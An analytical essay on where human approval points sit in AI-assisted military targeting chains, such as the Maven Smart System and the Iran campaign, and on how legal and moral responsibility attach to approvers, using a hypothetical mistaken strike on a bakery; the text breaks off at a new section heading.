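# Where human approval must sit in AI-enabled targeting chains to preserve accountability

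## The targeting chain and where people approve

Targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. The targeting chain is the series of steps armed forces follow, from naming a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Over the past decade, the United States and other countries have added artificial intelligence to this chain. Software now picks objects out of imagery, merges intelligence feeds, ranks targets and matches weapons to them.

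The main assurance from commanders who use such software is that a person still decides. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command ran the 2026 air campaign against Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

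Cooper's assurance is hard to assess because many people are involved in a strike and several of them approve something. An approval point is a step at which a named person can let a target or a strike proceed or stop it. The approval is only nominal if that person lacks the information, time or authority to refuse on good grounds.

### One planned target, from database to missile

A walled military compound that US analysts have known about for years would go through the six phases of the joint targeting cycle, which is governed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Staffs may work on several phases at once, but each phase feeds into the next.

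In phase one, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, issues objectives and guidance. The guidance covers which kinds of target take priority, what counts as adequate identification, what the force may do to targets, and who else may validate them or approve the target list. The commander need not mention the compound at this stage, but it will still have to meet these criteria.

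Phase two is target development. Analysts open an electronic folder on the compound and record its function, its location, its weak points and the exact spots a weapon should hit. Target vetting then checks whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Target validation checks whether the target is lawful and fits both the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, against whom and on whose authority force may be used. If the compound passes, a validation board puts it on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some kinds of attack are prohibited. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as schools and hospitals.

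Vetting is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional, reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterization or may also have a civilian use, and warn that vetting everything would overstretch the intelligence agencies. An agency's answer also doesn't bind the commander. It is meant to clarify the risk, not "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The commander is therefore solely responsible for hitting the compound, even though the agencies may hold most of the knowledge about it.

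In phase three, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would produce the desired damage. Trained staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. If the expected harm exceeds a set level, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In phase four, the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends a draft priority list of nominated targets compiled by staff, normally from the air component. The commander decides on the basis of a briefing and the list, which includes the compound as one entry and may hold more targets than the force can hit in the period. Planners then assign aircraft and missiles and issue the orders.

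Phase five is mission planning and the attack. Units confirm that the compound still matters to the plan and that its location is right. A further human review takes place 24 to 48 hours before a strike of this kind, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report on the missile that killed schoolchildren in the Iranian town of Minab. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources, mostly unnamed, described common practice and could not say whether anyone had asked for a comparison before the Minab strike. After the review, the crew launches. In phase six, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

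The people who judged what the compound was may have done so long before it reached the people who order the strike. Albergotti describes a target list that the United States has built over decades. The doctrine gives intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if much time has passed since validation, but this only helps if they use it.

### Targets that appear during the operation

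The compound is an example of deliberate targeting, in which forces strike targets planned in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that forces find or confirm during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. It has its own shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

Intelligence staff and aircrews find a possible target, such as a missile launcher on a road. They then fix it, confirming its identity and exact position, and track it so that nobody loses sight of it. In the step that the doctrine calls "target", operations staff validate the launcher against the law of war and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain a decision from whoever holds engagement authority, the power to order a strike. The engaging unit then attacks and makes a first assessment.

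In principle, dynamic targeting keeps every check from the longer cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigor in both kinds of targeting, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go from finding a target to engaging it with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For the most urgent targets, the doctrine favors giving authority to the command post with the best information. This is sensible, but it also means that one small group may identify the target, judge its legality and order the attack.

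Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap. Planners can prepare an attack on a mobile launcher weeks ahead and leave the timing open until someone locates it. Much of the planning is deliberate, and the last part is dynamic.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-documented example of AI in this chain is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with the search of drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents to describe the system's functions.

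Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. The system merges data feeds (179 of them in Central Command's version in 2024) onto a single map. When a user selects a detected object, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it and shows the time to strike, the distance and the fuel each would need. The user can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

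This work spans much of the targeting cycle. Detection belongs to target development, or to the find step for a dynamic target. Asset ranking belongs to phases three and four, and the order to phase five. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those transfers were slow, but they also meant that another person looked at the target. Stanley's description does not make clear whether the software includes an equivalent check.

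CSIS also quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell backed by more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive evidence of output, but it includes no error rate and implies that about a hundredth as many people were available to notice a mistake.

Officials have confirmed on the record the outline of how the US military used AI in targeting against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts a March 2026 talk in which Stanley said that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, and generated courses of action, including the munitions to use. Cooper referred to "advanced AI tools" without naming any.

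In a Washington Post passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026), two anonymous sources said that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Albergotti describes a more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents, though he also writes that Maven can suggest targets. He adds that the military was then using AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites already on a list.

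The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for an attack. If this is true, it would matter more than the system's other functions in determining who answers for a strike. Under the doctrine, a military lawyer advises the commander on those legal grounds, and a lawyer who starts from a machine's finished justification is in a different position from one who starts from the facts. But the claim rests on press accounts. CSIS lists six baseline capabilities from Palantir's own documents, and none is legal review of strikes, though CSIS calls the list nonexhaustive.

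### The scale in Iran

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Over 38 days they struck more than 13,000 targets, 4,000 of them dynamic, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's remarks reported in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

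That works out at one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and about 340 a day over the campaign, some 105 of them dynamic. These figures don't show how long each target was reviewed, because many people work in parallel and a target struck in the first hour may have been on a list for years. Just Security asks how much scrutiny anyone could have applied at such a pace. The concern applies most to the 4,000 dynamic targets, where little of the checking can have happened in advance.

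Claims about Maven's contribution need more care than the strike totals. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" the 13,000 strikes, which could mean that the software proposed most of the targets or very few. He also said that they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that the time needed to synchronize targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Seconds is plausible for a data search or a ranking of aircraft, but not for a person reading a target folder.

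The historical comparisons are also hard to reconcile. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Cooper put the effort at nearly double the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. They may have been measuring different things.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and three kinds of answerability

Maven is an AI decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US directive on autonomy in weapons uses a similar definition, and most of the diplomatic debate has been about such weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that this focus has overshadowed uses of AI that may be more influential. They are also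 wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgment, when in many cases it appears to weaken it. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

A single tap on a screen can separate the two categories. Janes (2026), a defense publisher, understands from Palantir representatives that the software behind Maven can automate the process to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. Without that approval step, the same equipment would be an autonomous weapon system. The step's value for accountability depends on what the soldier knew before approving the target.

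"Responsible" has more than one meaning here. Legal responsibility is liability under law. Individuals are liable for crimes they commit or order, and commanders are also criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates (command responsibility). Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame, given what they knew, should have known and could have done. Accountability means that one person must explain a decision to another who can judge it and impose consequences.

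A person can be accountable for a strike without being guilty of a crime or deserving blame. Suppose an officer approves the strike on the compound in good faith, relying on a folder that is ten years out of date. She has probably committed no crime, though she may deserve some blame if the date was in front of her. Either way, she can owe an investigator a full explanation. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

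### The approval points in order

Six approval points run through the chain.

1. System and settings. Before any target appears, someone approves the software for use and fixes its settings, such as how confident an image model must be before it marks an object. The choice affects every later target, and the person making it sees none of them.

2. The target list. A board validates each target, sometimes after vetting, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the priority list.

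3. Delegation of authority. The commander decides who else may order a strike, and under what limits. Most of this happens in phase one, but it takes effect when a particular target comes up and someone has to know whether the decision is theirs.

4. The final decision. The holder of engagement authority orders the attack, relying on what other people and the software have assembled.

5. Abort. Until the weapon is beyond recall, a crew or controller can still stop the attack. The doctrine has identification continue throughout the engagement, so that a change on the ground can alter the decision.

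6. Review after the strike. Analysts report the damage and may recommend another attack, which a commander can order or refuse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list four products of this phase: assessments of battle damage, of how the munitions performed and of collateral damage, and recommendations on reattack. Whether the people who approved the strike had good grounds is a matter for a separate investigation, if anyone opens one.

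## When an approver is responsible in law

The law of armed conflict has no category of "approver". The closest provision is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The treaty text (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977) requires these people to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so that duty can also fall on the crew.

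This covers much of the targeting chain. A commander who orders a strike decides upon it, and a targeting officer who assembles the strike package plans it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, also assigns military lawyers part of the duty to verify. The official who approved the AI system months earlier is harder to include, because there was not yet an attack to plan or decide upon.

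States negotiating the treaty disagreed about what "feasible" meant. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, recounts that some delegations, including the British, took it to mean whatever was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of the operation. In its commentary, the ICRC calls this reading too broad because it could put the mission ahead of civilians. Under the rule West derives for AI, a force must use software where feasible if it identifies targets better than the available staff, and may not rely on it if the staff do better. A force can apply this rule only if someone has measured how well both the software and the staff identify targets.

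The United States has not joined the Protocol, though Just Security treats Article 57 as customary law that binds the country anyway. More importantly for an individual approver, a breach of Article 57 is not a crime under international law. The breach can make the state responsible, as *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains, but holding a person responsible requires more than the breach itself.

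| Route | Who answers | What an accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal liability | Anyone who commits, orders or assists a war crime | The prohibited act, normally with intent and knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A superior with effective control | A subordinate's crime, knowledge of it or a legal substitute for knowledge, and a failure to prevent or punish it |
| Dereliction of duty (US military law) | A service member | A duty, actual or presumed awareness of it, and a willful or negligent failure to perform it |
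| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its armed forces |

### A strike to test the routes on

Suppose US aircraft are bombing targets in a country that has joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. An AI decision-support system recommends a bakery on the edge of a town as a target. It wrongly identifies the building as a drone workshop, with 91 percent confidence, because vans come and go at night and crates fill the yard.

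Standing orders require a major on the targeting staff to compare every AI recommendation with imagery less than 30 days old. A recent image shows racks of bread, but the major doesn't open it. A colonel with engagement authority reads a one-page summary, asks about the collateral damage estimate and approves the strike after two minutes. The bomb kills eleven bakers. The general who commands both officers doesn't know that the targeting staff routinely skip the image check.

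The location matters because the United States has not joined the Statute. Unless the UN Security Council refers a situation to it, the Court can normally try US officers only for crimes committed on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction.

### Direct criminal liability

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. Anyone who commits, orders or knowingly assists such a crime can be liable. If the colonel had known that the building was a bakery, the machine's recommendation would be no defense. An order from the general would be a defense only if the colonel was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful.

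But the colonel did not know, and Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014, according to Spadaro, the Court's appeals judges interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime.

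In the bakery case, this leads to an acquittal. The colonel meant to bomb that building, but he believed it was a drone workshop, which would be a lawful target, so he did not intend to attack a civilian object. The major held the same false belief. She was careless in not opening the image, but she also lacked the intent. A charge of assisting the colonel's crime fails because he committed none.

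Awkwardly, the intent rule puts the major outside the definition of a war crime because she did not open the image. If she had opened it and passed the target anyway, she could have faced a charge. A prosecutor might argue that someone who deliberately avoids the truth should count as knowing it, but that argument fits poorly with an officer who was merely busy.

#### Would recklessness be enough?

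Additional Protocol I has a different mental standard. Article 85 treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach, and so a war crime, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. Spadaro notes that, according to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Recklessness means, roughly, knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, meets neither standard.

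Suppose that, in the bakery example, the colonel had read a report that the system had wrongly labeled three of the last 20 buildings it recommended. He would probably still not be guilty under Article 30, because he would have been aware of a 15 percent risk of harm, not that the harm would occur. But a prosecutor would have a real case under the recklessness standard, because the colonel knew that the system often failed, a quick check was available, and he didn't ask whether anyone had done it.

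Such a case would not be easy, because some uncertainty about targets is unavoidable in war and no court has said how much is acceptable. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds no agreement even on the error rate that would make an autonomous weapon system (AWS) unlawful in itself. A 15 percent risk of error might be justified if the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but indefensible if it is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

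Recklessness seems the better standard for AI-assisted approval, because a responsible approver should be considering known error rates. But few US approvers are likely to face a court that applies it. The Rome Statute's definition of the offense uses the word "intentionally", and Bo cites a 2008 decision of the Court that requires direct intent for crimes of this kind. According to Just Security, the US war crimes statute covers murder, mutilation and the intentional infliction of serious injury, and excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. Even the wider standard has a limit, since Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) concludes that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly.

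Knowledge is even harder to prove when a person's approval comes long before the system acts. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with autonomous cyber operations, describes how a commander can authorize a system in advance and later deny knowing what it did. The official who set the software's confidence threshold could make the same claim, but the colonel can't, because he approved this particular building as a target.

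### Command responsibility and where it came from

Soldiers often use "command responsibility" to mean a commander's general duty to answer for whatever happens in the unit. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, uses it this way for a commander who has 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation. West distinguishes this professional idea from the criminal doctrine, which deals with crimes by other people. At the bakery, the doctrine would concern the general, because if the colonel were guilty of anything, it would be for ordering the strike himself.

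The elements of command responsibility are broadly the same in every version. A superior must have effective control over subordinates, must know of their crimes or have another state of mind that the law accepts in place of knowledge, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. The knowledge standard has changed the most.

The first landmark case was the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who commanded in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops massacred civilians on a vast scale. Yamashita argued that he had not ordered the killings and had not known about them because his communications had broken down. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946. The commission never made clear whether it thought he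 knew about the killings, and critics have long argued that it punished him for his rank.

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew of a breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power.

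The Yugoslav tribunal settled the meaning of a similar phrase in its own statute, "had reason to know", in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured detainees. The judges convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more senior figure, because he did not have effective control over the camp. In 2001 the appeal judges held that a superior must have had information that put him on notice of the crimes, and that neglecting to look for such information was not enough. Extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network show that the tribunal later applied the same test and considered the particular superior's situation when it inferred knowledge from circumstantial evidence.

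#### Two standards in the Rome Statute

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, drafted in 1998, separates military commanders from civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he or she knew that troops were carrying out crimes or would soon do so. Ignorance is no defense for a commander who, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" this. A civilian superior is liable only if he or she "either knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" as much. The civilian standard also requires that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. (Lawyers usually cite the two provisions as Articles 28(a) and 28(b), though the Court's edition numbers them 28(1) and 28(2).)

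A general can therefore be liable for failing to find out. In 2009, judges of the Court read "should have known" as an active duty to keep informed about one's troops, which goes further than Čelebići. A defense secretary who is not effectively acting as a military commander is held to a more lenient standard and is liable only if they ignored a clear warning.

Just Security's analysis of Minab wrongly applies the test for civilians, which is whether commanders knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The right test for officers at Central Command would be whether they should have known. This makes the knowledge requirement considerably easier to meet, but it does not change the result.

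The 2009 ruling came in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges who convicted him in 2016 defined effective control as "the material ability to prevent or repress the commission of the crimes" or to refer them to the authorities. They listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, to discipline people, to withdraw forces from an area, and to control weapons and money. They also treated preventing crimes, repressing them and referring them for prosecution as separate duties, so a commander who fails in any one may be liable.

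In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had made serious errors in concluding that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures, partly because they had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. A general hundreds of miles from a targeting cell could make a similar argument, though probably a weaker one if the cell's software logs every approval and he can read the log from his desk.

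### Why the doctrine fails after an honest mistake

The prosecution of the general in the bakery case fails because Article 28 makes him answerable for crimes by the forces under his control, and those forces committed no crime. It fails even though he had effective control over the major and the colonel, could have discovered that the staff were skipping the image check, and did nothing about it.

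One way around this would be to treat the software as the wrongdoer. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's relationship with a soldier. According to Spadaro's account of their argument, a commander can withdraw or replace the system, change its instructions, and limit it to certain areas, targets or times.

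Spadaro answers that commanders do all of this with ordinary weapons, and nobody treats a missile as a subordinate. Most of the Bemba signs of control make sense only between people. A commander can't deter software with the threat of punishment or refer it to a prosecutor. Effective control in the legal sense means the ability to do such things, so a commander doesn't have it over a machine, however tightly he controls the machine. This seems right insofar as the doctrine is about discipline. It applies even more strongly to decision-support software, which doesn't launch weapons.

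Even if a court accepted software as a subordinate, it would still have to find a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the prohibited act is enough, without a guilty mind. They draw on the rule that a superior can be liable even if the subordinate has a personal excuse, such as a mental disorder. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptions for people who could normally form intent, which a machine never can. Article 22 of the Statute also supports her position, because it requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused.

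The general's human subordinates, the major and the colonel, lacked intent, so neither committed a war crime that the general could have prevented or punished. The "should have known" standard doesn't make him responsible, because it covers his subordinates' crimes and he should have known only about their carelessness. The same problem arises with the Minab strike if it was an honest error, as the preliminary inquiry found.

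The doctrine is more useful once a commander has had a warning. Spadaro argues that the first error may not be a crime by anyone, but that it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. After that, the superior may have to retrain operators, demand reports on each attack, restrict where and when they use the system, or order them to stop using it until engineers have fixed it. If the general ignores the bakery strike and a colonel bombs another bakery in the same way, the general is more likely to be legally responsible.

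How much worse depends on the dispute about intent. Spadaro's argument still requires the subordinate in the second strike to have the mental state for a war crime. If recklessness is enough, a colonel who knows about the first bakery and again doesn't ask for the image may have that mental state. If the Court requires virtual certainty, even several earlier mistakes will rarely be enough. Commanders could then receive many warnings without becoming criminally liable.

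### Does AI create an accountability gap?

On these facts, eleven people are dead and at least two officers did their jobs badly, but nobody has committed a war crime. Many critics of military AI call this an accountability gap, but the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks the complaint is misdirected.

Heller's *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) compares autonomous weapons with war as humans already fight it. Normally reliable missiles sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and soldiers sometimes attack a civilian vehicle that they sincerely mistake for an enemy tank, but neither is a crime. Heller argues that an accountability gap caused by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the gap that exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he expects machines to identify targets more accurately.

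West reaches a similar conclusion and also distinguishes malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. Both can happen without human fault, and West accepts that errors are more likely in systems that use AI. In other cases, West asks whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorized it properly and met the duties of command if something went wrong. A commander who fails this test is liable if a war crime results. The bakery commanders fail it, but no war crime results, so this test does not make them liable.

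Bo agrees with Heller that the gap already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare its size with and without AI. Militaries publish few statistics on human targeting errors, and an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in the next battle. Her main objection is that human and machine errors are hard to separate. At the bakery, somebody chose the training data, the model misread the vans, the summary made the result look reliable, and the colonel relied on it. It would be odd to call this a machine error or to blame it all on the colonel.

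She therefore expects the criminal law to change. If people mostly supervise machines, more cases will depend on what they failed to do. Courts may focus less on intent and more on knowledge of risk, asking what a developer or user could have foreseen. She also warns against simply blaming the nearest human. Investigators and the public often kept blaming pilots even as autopilots took over more of the flying. No court decisions have yet tested her claims, because as of 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. The exchange ended with Heller's *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to Bo and other critics.

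Heller's argument is stronger under current law. If a human analyst had misread the vans without any software, the colonel would be just as innocent of a war crime. But the result of his test depends on whether one counts the error rate or the number of wrong strikes. If a targeting cell goes from striking ten buildings a week with 10 percent wrong to striking 100 a week with AI and 5 percent wrong, its error rate halves, but the number of wrong strikes for which nobody is criminally liable rises from one a week to five. Heller could reply that a faster campaign may hit the same number of targets in less time, or end the war sooner. It might, but that depends on how militaries use the extra capacity, and better image recognition doesn't settle that.

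Bo is also right that the debate about autonomous weapons fits decision-support systems poorly. These systems have a human approver, so a court can always examine someone's state of mind. Spadaro prefers to keep a human in sufficient control to be directly responsible, because a superior's responsibility can then follow from that person's. An approval helps with this only if it gives the approver real information. The colonel's one-page summary contained almost nothing that a court could use to establish guilty knowledge.

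### Dereliction of duty

US military law has a much lower threshold. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for the US armed forces, makes dereliction of duty an offense. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove intent to hit civilians. Just Security considers this the most realistic criminal charge for Minab, if investigators can tie the failure to update the target data to a specific person.

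The major in the bakery case faces a strong case for dereliction because her standing orders required the image check, she knew about them, and she didn't do the check. The colonel's liability depends on his own orders. If they required him to confirm that someone had checked recent imagery, he was derelict too. If they allowed him to approve on the basis of a summary, he may have done exactly what the Air Force asked of him. The general had a duty to supervise, but a prosecutor would need to define reasonable supervision and show that he fell short of it.

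An approver's exposure to this charge therefore depends heavily on how precisely the duty is written down. The Cove article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander acting on an AI-derived recommendation, and suggests procedures that units could adopt. In one, the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorizing a strike. Another is a list of questions for the legal officer, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The article proposes these procedures to improve decisions, but they would also make it far easier to establish afterwards who had neglected which step.

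The charge has two weaknesses. First, it reaches few people outside the armed forces. Just Security describes it as confined to uniformed service members, and although the Code also covers some civilians who accompany forces in the field, it does not cover a civilian intelligence analyst in Washington or an engineer at a software company. Second, it describes the wrong oddly, because convicting the major of dereliction would establish that she skipped a check, while the eleven deaths would be a consequence of the offense and not part of its definition.

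### The responsibility of the state

The state has the fewest defenses. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility intact, so the state could still be responsible even if every officer were acquitted.

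Customary law supports the same conclusion. The UN's International Law Commission codified the rules on state responsibility in 2001. Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs, such as armed forces, to the state, and Article 8 covers people acting under a state's instructions or control. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* bases responsibility for an autonomous operation on Article 4, because a state organ authorized it. How much control anyone had over the system afterwards doesn't matter for this purpose. The colonel and the major both belong to a state organ, so the United States can't avoid responsibility for the bakery by blaming the software.

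Responsibility still requires a breach of the law. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military objectives as objective, which would make the bakery strike a violation whatever the colonel believed. It reports that the US considers an attack lawful if the attacker had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. On that view, the question is whether the belief was reasonable, and the unopened image would count heavily against it. Under either view, the image would be strong evidence that the major had not done "everything feasible" to verify the target, as Article 57 requires.

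This may help the bakers' families less than it seems to. The claim normally belongs to the state where they lived, and that state needs either a settlement with the United States or a court that both governments accept. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also points out that responsibility between states creates no duty to show the record of an authorization to a legislature, an independent oversight body or the public. A government can pay compensation without disclosing who approved the strike or what was in the summary the colonel read.

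## When an approver is morally responsible

Nobody in the bakery example committed a war crime, but the major and the colonel may both deserve moral blame for the deaths, because people blame each other for carelessness as well as for what they intend.

Philosophers usually make blame depend on control and knowledge. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to a person overseeing a delivery drone. She is responsible for a crash only if she caused or contributed to it, and if she understood why it was happening and how to prevent it.

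Someone who approves a machine's recommendation has control over the strike if refusing would stop it and their own view of the target affects their decision. An officer who approves everything helps to cause each strike but controls very little. The knowledge condition covers the building and the software, including how often the software is wrong about such buildings. Ignorance excuses an approver only if it isn't the approver's fault, and the colonel could have learned about the bread racks by asking one question.

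### Can a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With ordinary machines, he argues, the operating manual divides responsibility between operator and manufacturer. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. One of his examples is an office elevator that adapts to traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

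Matthias doubts that human approval, the obvious remedy, works. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. More generally, he thinks people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. Armed forces buy targeting software for exactly these advantages in information and speed.

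This argument is weaker for targeting than it seems, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. One recent photograph, for example, would have refuted the case for bombing the bakery. Matthias also dismisses error statistics because they can't guarantee that a given output is right. But an officer who knows the error rate and strikes without checking is reckless, which is a familiar ground for blame.

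Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned of the risk, or been unable to predict what the aircraft would learn. The commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

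The commander arguably accepted the risk by sending the aircraft, just as we hold an officer who orders artillery fire responsible if the shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for machines that really choose their own targets. He compares those machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them and yet can't bear full responsibility themselves.

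Software that mistakes a bakery for a workshop is much more like the artillery shell than the child soldier, so on Sparrow's own reasoning the officers are responsible for that mistake. But he also sees a problem with human approval. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether we can still blame the pilot if an icon is wrong. He leaves the question open. The answer surely depends on what other information the pilot could check, and how quickly.

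Villar is more pessimistic in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026). She accepts software that displays information for people to interpret. But she argues that software that produces finished target profiles removes the context an approver needs to judge whether a target is lawful, and so reduces approval to "nominal input". Her argument fits the colonel's one-page summary well, but it doesn't apply to all such software, since a profile can come with the images behind it, and the major had a recent image available.

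The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a case where the responsibility that can be assigned under leading theories is less than strong intuitions suggest it should be. There can therefore be a gap even when someone is to blame. At the bakery, the blame that the two officers deserve for carelessness may seem too little for eleven deaths.

### Meaningful human control

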